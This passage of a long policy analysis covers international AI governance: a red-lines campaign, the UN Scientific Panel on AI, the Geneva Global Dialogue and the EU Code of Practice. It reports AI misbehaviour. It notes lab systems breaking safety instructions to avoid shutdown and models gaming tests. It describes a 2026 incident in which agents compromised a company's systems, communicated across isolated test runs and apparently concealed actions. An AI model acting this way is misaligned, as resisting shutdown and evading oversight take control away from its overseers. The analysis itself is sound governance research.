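The call's vagueness makes it easy to criticize. Governments could sign an agreement on "unacceptable risks" while each understood the term differently. Such an agreement may do little to restrain them. Every member state adopted the UNESCO recommendation, which opposes mass surveillance, yet in his September speech Türk described digital surveillance as an increasingly powerful tool of repression in several countries, naming Angola, Myanmar and Serbia.

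In reply, the article on the OECD's site proposes that experts first describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then study cases in between until little doubt remains. This could work for self-replication, but it works less well for "power-seeking", which the article tentatively defines as an action that gives a system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". Installing a faster database would arguably meet that definition. The article also suggests a list of special cases, which is more promising, but someone would have to keep updating it as systems changed.

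Verification is a more serious problem, as the campaign's supporters acknowledge. The article considers whether developers can prove that today's language models will stay within a red line and concludes that "probably they cannot". Engineers do not understand how these models work internally well enough to reliably estimate their risk of failure. If they did, the article adds, they would probably find that the models do cross the line, because training a system to imitate people can also teach it undesirable human behaviour.

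Supporters reply that society should set the standard according to the protection it needs, and that developers are responsible for meeting it. Nuclear regulators require an extremely low probability of failure, even from operators who do not yet know how to build a plant that safe. The principle is hard to fault, since a builder who cannot show that a bridge will stand may not open it, even if nobody knows how to do the calculation.

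But if many current systems could not pass, a strictly enforced red line would keep them off the market until developers invented something safer, which is close to a moratorium. That is hard to reconcile with the campaign's website, which presents red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree and as a way to let safe innovation continue. Accepting weaker evidence of compliance, such as a fixed set of tests, would make the lines acceptable to more governments but let through some of the failures they are meant to prevent. The call does not specify how strict the evidence should be, although this choice matters more than the wording of any particular line.

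The organisers have two replies to concerns about the absence of the United States. They point out that the nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties date from the Cold War, when the superpowers distrusted each other at least as much as they do now. They also cite the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which smaller states and campaigners concluded without the largest military powers. These replies support different strategies. The superpowers joined the Cold War treaties because they expected to gain from them, whereas the later bans bind only the states that joined. A frontier AI treaty without the United States would not cover most of the companies it was meant to regulate.

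The organisers have some evidence that Washington's position is less fixed than Kratsios made it sound. He objected to control by international bodies, which does not rule out a direct agreement with China, and the organisers note on their website that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails on AI at their summit in 2026. They also cite a dispute from early that year, in which Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the Department of War. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to keep the same limits. The dispute shows that a company can hold a red line even when doing so hurts it, but it is poor evidence that governments will agree on one, because Anthropic was resisting its own government.

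Türk's speech hinted at another approach in its request to countries in AI's supply chains. The most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands and Japan. Together, those suppliers could in principle make access to new hardware conditional on inspections, and the condition would apply to American developers even without US consent. But the suppliers would be acting against the wishes of the United States, which most of them rely on for defence.

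## The UN scientific panel on AI

The red lines campaigners had wanted the UN's Scientific Panel to publish a brief on clear and verifiable red lines. This was optimistic, because the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy. It has still warned governments twice about loss of control over AI, in a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and in a shorter brief on 21 September. The panel's co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, the journalist who announced the red lines call at the UN.

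### From an advisory report to resolution 79/325

Guterres appointed an advisory group on AI in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Member states promised both in the Global Digital Compact the same month. The advisory group included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, so at least one prominent advocate was involved in the proposal. But he was one of about forty advisers, and the idea goes back at least to the French and Canadian proposal of 2018, so it would probably have reached the UN without him.

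The compact left the details to later negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The resolution provides for a panel of 40 experts, an annual report and shorter thematic briefs on pressing issues. It requires the panel's reports to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and limits its work to "the non-military domain".

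Both limits look like concessions made to reach consensus, but the speeches at the adoption don't show which governments asked for them or what anyone received in return. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations. He said it had protected two priorities, help for poorer countries to build their own AI capacity and a real part for them in AI governance. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence. Neither delegate complained that the panel would be unable to make recommendations.

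The negotiators of resolution 79/325 probably inherited the military exclusion from the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. That resolution, which the United States sponsored in March 2024, covered only non-military systems.

The military exclusion still matters to advocates because losing control of an AI system in weapons or military networks could do immediate harm. The panel has interpreted the exclusion broadly, leaving out autonomous weapons as well as the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in military matters.

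The American position hardened after the Assembly approved the panel. That day, the US delegate did not demand a vote on the AI resolution, but did demand one on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. Less than six months later, the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members.

### Forty members and a vote of 117 to 2

*UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that more than 2,600 people from 140 countries were candidates for the panel. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a government could object to one candidate only by voting against the entire list or abstaining. The members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. They come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two each.

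Only a small share of the panel's members work on catastrophic risk, though the exact figure is unknown because the published list gives members' countries but not their research fields. Bengio is the only member widely known for warning of an AI catastrophe, although a few others, such as the Australian member Qinghua Lu, work on AI safety more generally. Ressa described the panel as made up of physicists, doctors, economists and computer scientists, with one philosopher and one journalist, herself. Advocates are much better represented in the panel's leadership, since both co-chairs have campaigned for international limits on AI.

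In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Another 72 member states did not vote. The American representative expressed a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

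Her objection does not quite fit the panel itself, which is not allowed to recommend rules, let alone impose them. It makes more sense as a worry about what comes next, because governments that accept a UN account of the dangers may find it easier to agree on UN rules. That is roughly what the advocates hope will happen.

Paraguay also voted against the list and Tunisia abstained, but the UN's summary gives no reason for either vote. Ukraine abstained because of the member Russia had nominated. Its delegate said this expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Ukraine otherwise supported the panel and joined an EU statement welcoming it.

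The large majority is weak evidence of support for the advocates' cause. No speech in the UN's summary of the meeting mentions loss of control. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, wanted developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance. China separately asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain's delegate asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

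### Loss of control in the preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026. At the launch of its preliminary report, Ressa said the members had written it together "in about a month and a half", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the briefing. A full report is due in 2027.

The panel's haste shows in parts of the report. In the executive summary, the panel writes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the chapter on the economy, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the claim applies only to the United States. The mistake is minor, but many like it would undermine the panel's aim of being the world's reference on AI.

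The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It adds that some models can recognise when they are being tested and give misleading results. These findings differ in how strongly they are worded and how well they are supported.

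| Finding | How the panel words it | Support it gives |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down | As a fact | A 2024 survey of research on AI deception |
| The risk of losing control of agents rises as they gain autonomy | As a fact: it "grows significantly" | No reference of its own |
| AI that writes code for new AI makes loss of control more likely | Partly as something "some forecasters expect" | A report that developers use AI for 75% of their new code |
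| Capabilities are outrunning risk management, with possible catastrophe | "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | None where it appears, in the executive summary |

The second row is the most surprising, since the panel makes nine points about AI agents in one section and only the one on loss of control has no reference. The survey in the first row is also an odd choice, because it predates the best-known experiments in which language models resisted being shut down. Better evidence was available for both claims, so the weak sourcing more likely comes from the six-week schedule than from the science. It still gives a government that wants to dismiss the report an easy way to do so.

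The panel doesn't give confidence levels for its findings, whereas the UN's climate panel grades many of its own with terms such as "high confidence". According to a disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested claims had needed the most evidence and negotiation. Her account is plausible for a group of 40, but readers can't check it because the panel doesn't publish which claims members disputed or dropped.

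The panel also lists seven examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment and the use of AI by terrorists to make biological weapons. Loss of control is not among the seven, but the report does not estimate how likely it is or when it might happen. At the launch, Bengio said that some researchers think AI progress has reached a plateau, while some people in the companies expect AI to be improving itself within 18 months to two years. He called himself "agnostic" between these forecasts and said governments need policies that would work under either.

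The panel's warning relies partly on earlier ones. The panel cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the main risks of misalignment, the evidence dilemma, and the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

Passages about loss of control fill roughly two of the preliminary report's 39 pages, counted from the start of the summary to the end of the text. The press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists seven subject areas, from agriculture to children's safety, and loss of control falls under one that also covers cyberattacks and energy use. The panel also describes an AI system that helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease, and a translation system for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". For many of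 the governments that voted for the panel, such a mistranslation is probably a more pressing AI risk than an agent that refuses to shut down.

News coverage emphasized catastrophic harm more than the report did. Both Shein and Business Standard (2026) led with the warning that nobody can guarantee AI will not cause such harm. The warning comes from Bengio's quotation in the press release; the closest passage in the report is about agents that violate instructions. A co-chair can thus direct most of the publicity to a few pages of a broad report, and many readers will take his words for the finding of all 40 members.

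### The brief on AI agents and misalignment

In July the panel named some likely subjects for its thematic briefs: the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance, and AI in fields such as space, courts and financial markets. The list was open-ended and did not include AI agents, but the first brief, which appeared on 21 September as an unedited advance version, was about misaligned agents.

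The reason was the Hugging Face break-in. Between May and July 2026, the OpenAI agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, without a human directing each step.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not investigate the incident itself. It relied on disclosures by the two companies, wider research and an inquiry by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to the official summary of its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel's contribution was to interpret this evidence. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long warned that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three "came together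 in a real system, not a laboratory" that summer.

In the July report, the only examples of systems breaking safety instructions to avoid being shut down came from laboratory settings. The panel now had a case in which agents had harmed a company that was not part of the experiment.

The panel offers two explanations of what went wrong. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better security measures would solve the problem unless the second explanation is also true, in which case a more capable agent may learn to plan around them. The panel writes that stopping this incident is "no assurance" that people can reliably control agents.

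The brief does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It acknowledges that some experts find human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely. It reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, through methods such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but makes no recommendations and leaves the choice to governments.

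The headlines left out most of this caution. According to the press release, "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and Xinhua, China's state news agency, led with that claim in *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). The UN's own news service went further in a story that Global Issues republished as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The panel made no such call in the brief, and its mandate would not have allowed it to.

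### Who is responsible when an agent misbehaves

Some researchers criticize the panel because they think it blames machines for the decisions of companies. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected in July to the panel's definition of AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". He argued that this wording leaves out the people who design and train these systems, and that policies based on the report would leave them out too. He also pointed out that the definition is hard to reconcile with the report's own statement that harm comes mainly from "design and deployment decisions".

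Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a similar case against the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory group that proposed the panel. They ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief, and argue that OpenAI's system did what OpenAI had built it to do. In their account, the company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They propose legal liability for the company as the remedy.

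Their account of the mechanism is closer to the panel's than they suggest. An agent that takes a harmful shortcut to a fixed goal is a standard example of misalignment, and the panel agrees that the immediate lesson was about neglected security. Their complaint about language is stronger. The panel explains that words like "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand and do not imply a humanlike mind, but later writes that agents "willingly" gave up a reward for the benefit of the group. Such wording could easily make a reader forget that a company had designed the test and trained the agents.

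The disagreement with the most practical importance is about liability. Tucker and colleagues note that a government can make a company pay for a break-in without first deciding whether AI might one day cause extinction, which is an advantage when experts disagree so widely about that risk. But the panel notes, in the passage they quote, that courts would have to decide what caused the damage and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for any single firm to cover. Liability works well for an incident the size of the Hugging Face break-in, but it does much less about the disasters that worry the advocates most, because a bankrupt company cannot compensate the victims.

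### What official standing is worth

Before 2026, advocates had to persuade each new summit host to keep severe risks on the programme, and the hosts in Paris and Delhi largely declined. The panel doesn't have this problem. In a briefing transcribed by the United Nations, Ressa told member states that they had created "a body with a mandate", unlike a summit or a communiqué. The panel must report every year, and its current members' terms outlast President Trump's. Its findings don't need approval from the UN or any government, so no delegation can remove a sentence about loss of control.

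Co-chairing the panel also gives Bengio access to governments. The panel released its brief as world leaders arrived in New York, and two days later he attended a Security Council meeting on AI as the panel's co-chair. The Council might have wanted him there anyway because he won the Turing Award, but a warning from a body appointed by the General Assembly is harder for a foreign ministry to ignore than one from the Future of Life Institute.

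The ban on recommendations hinders the advocates more than it first appears. At the July briefing, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role, and Ressa conceded that this "may sound like a cop-out". An AFP reporter then pointed out that the climate panel had spent decades describing a problem while governments failed to act. Bengio answered that facts get distorted when scientists mix them with preferences, and that he and Ressa remain free to argue for policies elsewhere.

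His answer is a good defence of the panel, though it depends on people telling his two roles apart. The panel does not always keep to the distinction. It writes in the July report that AI agents are a change that "demands action", that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that a UN platform is "one promising option" for talks between developers and governments. These are mild recommendations, even if the panel does not call them that. They are also too general to help a legislator, so the panel takes some of the political risk of giving advice without much of the benefit.

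The panel's broad scope can easily draw attention away from loss of control, which takes up two pages in 39. When the co-chairs met member states on 19 June, Bengio recalled, many of the questions were about the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that do not. But a panel devoted to loss of control would probably never have won 117 votes. Advocates got official standing for their concern by accepting a panel that would also address everyone else's.

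The panel's pace is a bigger problem for the annual report than for the briefs. The figures in the July report ran only to May, and the agents at OpenAI were already getting around their restrictions when the report came out. The brief came about two months after the break-in, which is quick for 40 people in 37 countries, though METR had published its own findings in August. The briefs look more useful for advocates, since each can focus on one subject while governments are still paying attention to it.

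Independence may be the panel's weakest point. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, describes bodies of this kind as a "fragile equilibrium". Governments want assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from politics to be believed. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Critics who already think the panel is too gentle with the companies can cite such ties, though the ties would not show that anyone altered a finding, and the brief is unflattering to OpenAI.

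The panel has clearly won attention and a regular place on the UN's agenda, but no well-known government decision, such as a regulator's order or a bill, yet gives one of its findings as a reason. Evidence that it has influenced a government would need to be that specific. The speeches at its creation and appointment don't count, because the panel had not published anything by then.

The panel may have influenced Singapore's proposal for an incident-reporting pilot, which came about a month after the panel's brief. In the brief, the panel reviewed aviation's methods and pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is the best argument for such a scheme. Leslie Teo, a panel member from Singapore, could have passed the idea on. But the Singapore Consensus already contained the main ideas, so the prime minister's advisers did not need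 the UN to suggest them.

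## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was a two-day meeting in Geneva open to all 193 UN member states, as well as companies, researchers and civil society groups. Bengio presented the UN panel's preliminary report to governments there on 6 July 2026. He reminded them that the report contained no policy recommendations and said that making them would be "your role to play", but the governments did not adopt any at the meeting.

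Under the General Assembly's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, participants discuss international cooperation and share best practices, with the aim that AI should help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health, education and other areas) and narrow digital divides. The resolution lists seven topics, which the organisers grouped into four themes on the UN's event page: the opportunities and implications of AI; AI divides; safe, secure and trustworthy AI, along with the compatibility of different countries' rules; and human rights, including transparency and human oversight.

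### Who came, and what the two AI powers did

The co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice of two small countries as an attempt to move such forums away from the Western governments that usually dominate them.

More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other counts range from 2,200, in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), to more than 4,200, in the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. Some of the higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend. The presidents of Estonia, Georgia and Iceland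 and the prime ministers of Luxembourg and Eswatini spoke. Most ministers had three minutes each before the microphone switched off automatically, but the organisers still ran out of time before every government on the list had spoken.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes this as participation "at the working level". Strickland called voluntary cooperation between government and industry "the only AI security approach agile enough" to meet new challenges without stifling innovation, and hoped that spreading American AI abroad would lead to "bilateral diplomacy". According to the session transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, she was cut off when her time ran out, before she had mentioned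 the UN. Her speech committed the United States to nothing, though it was milder than Kratsios's promise to "totally reject" global governance of AI.

China sent its minister of industry and information technology, who said his country had always supported the UN as the primary channel for governing AI. He offered developing countries help building their own AI capacity, praised Chinese open-source models for lowering costs, and invited everyone to a conference in Shanghai later that month.

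The United States and China both made firmer arrangements outside the Dialogue. In late June, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement favouring AI growth at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. El Salvador, whose ambassador was co-chairing the Dialogue, had just joined Pax Silica.

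### Guterres's four priorities

On the first morning, Secretary-General Guterres named four priorities, which the United Nations recorded in *Setting the Scene*. Near the end of his speech he warned, much as the advocates do, that people today may be the last who can still decide how humanity will live alongside machines. But he meant some of his priorities differently from how an AI safety researcher might understand them.

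**Safety** came closest to the advocates' aims. Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, but his only detailed safety proposal was a pledge on child safety. Companies would test any system children can access, under independent oversight. They would also prevent it from generating sexual images of children and make sure it connects a child in distress with human help.

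The Secretary-General used "red lines" to mean limits on what institutions do with AI. He said it must not entrench discrimination, and that humans must make the important decisions in courts, hospitals and policing. He did not mention systems that copy themselves or resist being shut down, the cases that matter most to people worried about loss of control. The campaign's favourite phrase had therefore become one of his priorities, but without the part of its meaning that was new. As with Türk's speech, the phrase alone is weak evidence of the campaign's influence.

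AI capacity meant money and skills for poorer countries. Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year, and that public investment in developing countries' AI capacity was "a rounding error" by comparison. More than 20 states had nominated centres for a new network to share expertise. Guterres promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI.

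Guterres's call for **transparency** was about environmental impact. He wanted companies to disclose the carbon, water and land their systems use, and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. He did not ask them under this heading to publish safety tests or report incidents.

He also repeated his call for a ban on weapons that select and kill people without human control, while acknowledging that the Dialogue covers only civilian AI.

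### What the co-chairs recorded

The meeting's main written result is a summary by its co-chairs, López and Tammsaar. Governments did not negotiate its wording or vote on it, so it is not binding. A government that dislikes a sentence can say it reflects only the co-chairs' impression. Diplomats can still quote the summary in later negotiations as a record of what many countries seemed to accept.

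The co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which roughly match the four themes. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces these areas.

| Theme of the meeting | Closest area of convergence |
|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access |
| AI divides | Gaps in computing power, data and skills require sustained investment, partnerships and access to technology |
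| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI; compatibility of rules | Nobody can govern AI alone; countries need inclusive approaches that work together |
| Human rights, transparency and oversight | Human rights, and especially children's safety from AI-related harms, matter throughout the life of a system |

These four areas barely cover severe risks. None of them mentions loss of control, cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and the word "safety" does not appear. Two of them include capacity. The discussion of safe, secure and trustworthy AI lasted almost three hours, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, but mainly the half of its theme about making rules compatible reached the list.

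Delegates had brought up severe risks. Georgia's president spoke of preventing "existential risks". Eswatini's prime minister said that AI systems must not determine "their own growth path outside clear human authority", and that voluntary principles were not enough. Bahrain's minister announced exploratory work towards a study of a global AI treaty. Five civil society coalitions also wanted the summary to contain red lines, including one on AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

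The co-chairs most likely left severe risks off the list because they were looking for points that nearly every delegation could accept. Such a list will include points that dozens of ministers made, such as the need for investment, and leave out a warning that only a few governments gave or that a powerful one would dispute. The omission is therefore good evidence that governments have not yet united around addressing severe risks, but not that they dismiss them.

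### Why capacity came first

The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Advocates' concern with safety was thus more widely shared among the non-governmental contributors than among the states that decide what the UN does.

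Developing countries have good reasons for their ranking. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Uganda's minister told the meeting that Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. Costa Rica's minister said that Latin America and the Caribbean, with more than 660 million people, had attracted 1% of global investment in AI. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and named four areas for practical work: capacity, finance, turning discussion into action, and coordination within the UN.

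Some ministers also feared that safety rules would burden their countries more than rich ones. Malawi's minister said his country lacked reliable energy, affordable data and scale, "yet we are expected to meet the same high standards". He said it could either accept unacceptable risks or be left behind. Indonesia's minister called for "capacity before compliance". Pakistan's minister said countries without frontier companies should help write the rules, because the harms of AI fall on those least able to absorb them.

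This competes somewhat with the advocates' aims whenever a meeting gives data centres more of ministers' limited time or the UN's limited money than it gives dangerous capabilities. The most substantive conflict is over open models, which Lesotho, Uzbekistan and China all promoted. A health ministry, for example, can adapt an open model to a local language and run it on its own computers without depending on a foreign company. But anyone can also strip the safeguards from such a model, which is why some advocates want to restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities. The two positions conflict less in most practical cases than in principle, since a system that translates medical advice into Tigrinya does not need the ability to design a pathogen.

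The two agendas support each other on oversight. Urvashi Aneja, who runs an Indian research studio, told the meeting that a lack of oversight capacity was "one of the least-discussed AI divides". ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* lists evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting among the areas where developing countries need help. A government that cannot test a model has to trust the developer, however strict its laws are. Zambia's ambassador, speaking for a group of countries that promotes capacity-building, asked for shared risk assessment tools and safety testing data. Advocates and national safety institutes could supply both, and might win allies by doing so.

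Guterres said his proposed fund would pay for "skills, data and affordable computing power". This would also serve the advocates' cause if the skills include testing models and investigating incidents, but spending most of the money on chips would spread the technology without the ability to supervise it.

### A forum without decisions

In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) advised the organisers against two days of scripted statements and proposed that the Geneva and New York sessions produce a roadmap, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Participants at a February meeting agreed that the agenda "must be selective and phased", according to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026). The Geneva programme still covered all seven topics in the resolution, and ministers read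 out statements on subjects ranging from flood warnings to school curricula.

Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, thinks the problem is more fundamental than the format. The people who built the internet disagreed about censorship and privacy but shared the aim of letting any network connect to any other. He argues that governments have no such shared aim for AI and cannot agree on whether to speed it up, restrain it or spread it. The comparison is useful because every network gained by connecting to the rest, whereas a limit on frontier AI requires the leading developers to give something up.

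Komaitis also accuses the UN of mistaking consultation for collaboration, because companies and civil society could speak but had no share in decisions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, addressed the meeting, but Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told Komaitis that some major frontier developers were absent. Komaitis also writes that developing countries' worries about economic exclusion remained largely disconnected from the main conversations, which is less convincing because those worries dominate the co-chairs' areas of convergence. Safety advocates have a stronger case that their concerns were heard and then left out. Even so, Komaitis calls the meeting "far from a failure", since it would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier.

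Defenders of the Dialogue point first to its membership. López told reporters that many states had been "eager to finally have a say", according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Most of them are not in the G7 and have no company that could sign a frontier safety commitment. Experts at a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues had mixed views, but several were optimistic. They thought the panel's report had given the UN a basis for discussing safety and security as well as capacity, and some considered Geneva the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance.

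Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues for a more modest role. It accepts that the Dialogue cannot constrain the United States or China, and suggests using it to link existing initiatives so that countries with different laws can at least compare risks and exchange incident reports. This would help advocates because an incident like the Hugging Face break-in is easier to act on if regulators in thirty countries describe it in the same terms, though shared terms would not oblige developers to report incidents.

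The other main argument for the Dialogue is that it gives advocates a regular place to bring evidence before every government, though regular sessions are not yet assured. The panel's members serve for three years, but the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the Dialogue. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and Chatham House points out that his successor could neglect the Dialogue but not abolish it.

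### What New York could decide

The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, possibly on the 3rd and 4th. The panel's first full annual report will be available by then, so delegates should have better evidence than they had in Geneva.

They will still have no power to ban a system, fine a company or bind a state, but they could agree on voluntary measures. Costa Rica has suggested what Chatham House calls "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which would mean shared terminology, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Governments and companies could also sign Guterres's child safety pledge, or take up the NYU proposal for a common way to evaluate frontier models. An evaluation framework would matter most to the advocates, but it would depend on developers giving testers access, and most of those developers answer to the US or Chinese government.

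The General Assembly would have to make larger decisions, such as whether to create the Global Fund, renew the Dialogue or invite states to negotiate a treaty. Its session coincides with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which will give governments an opportunity to extend the Dialogue or narrow its agenda. Advocates who want severe risks on that agenda need a group of governments to request it in the review. They could plausibly start with Eswatini, Bahrain and Germany, which told the Geneva meeting that it would set up its own AI safety and security institute.

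## Researchers as drafters of the EU Code of Practice

Bengio helped write EU rules before the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where he gave governments evidence and left the recommendations to them. From the autumn of 2024 until July 2025, he was one of 13 independent experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of tasks. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties are legally binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that neglect them.

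### The duties behind the Code

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties under Article 53 of the AI Act. It must document the model, inform the businesses that build on it, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy on copyright. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The few companies that make such models must:

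- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders.

The Act does not specify how thorough an evaluation must be or how much risk is tolerable. The Code supplies that detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code and adhere to it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods offer. A company that does not sign still has all its duties under the Act and must "demonstrate compliance through other means", as the Commission's *General FAQ*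 puts it, which in practice means persuading the regulator that its own method is good enough. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

Companies must follow the law whether or not they sign the code, and the AI Office can still investigate signatories and find their work inadequate.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to the Commission's announcement, which the European Office of Cyprus reposted as *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office could enforce them from August 2026 for new models and will be able to do so from August 2027 for models that were already on the market.

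### Who held the pen

The Commission appointed the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups in autumn 2024. One group wrote the chapters on transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote the chapter on safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists nine people on the title page of the safety and security chapter. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on assessing risks. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on how companies govern themselves.

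Several vice-chairs came from the circle that produced the reports and dialogues. Daniel Privitera was a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group concerned with severe risks, and Nitarshan Rajkumar had helped the British government set up its AI safety institute. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

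More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code, including developers, small firms, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, as the law firm Freshfields records in *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Participants commented on each draft, and the chairs decided what to change. For the last round, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set a 30 March deadline for written survey responses.

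Developers had an additional channel in the "provider workshops", which gave the companies that would have to follow the Code separate time with its drafters. In their introduction to the third draft, the chairs said they would gather feedback through these workshops, the survey and working group meetings. According to Jackson (2025), in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, the final text was due on 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

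### Loss of control in the list of risks

The drafts show what the researchers gained and lost, and comparing them with the Act shows how much they added to it.

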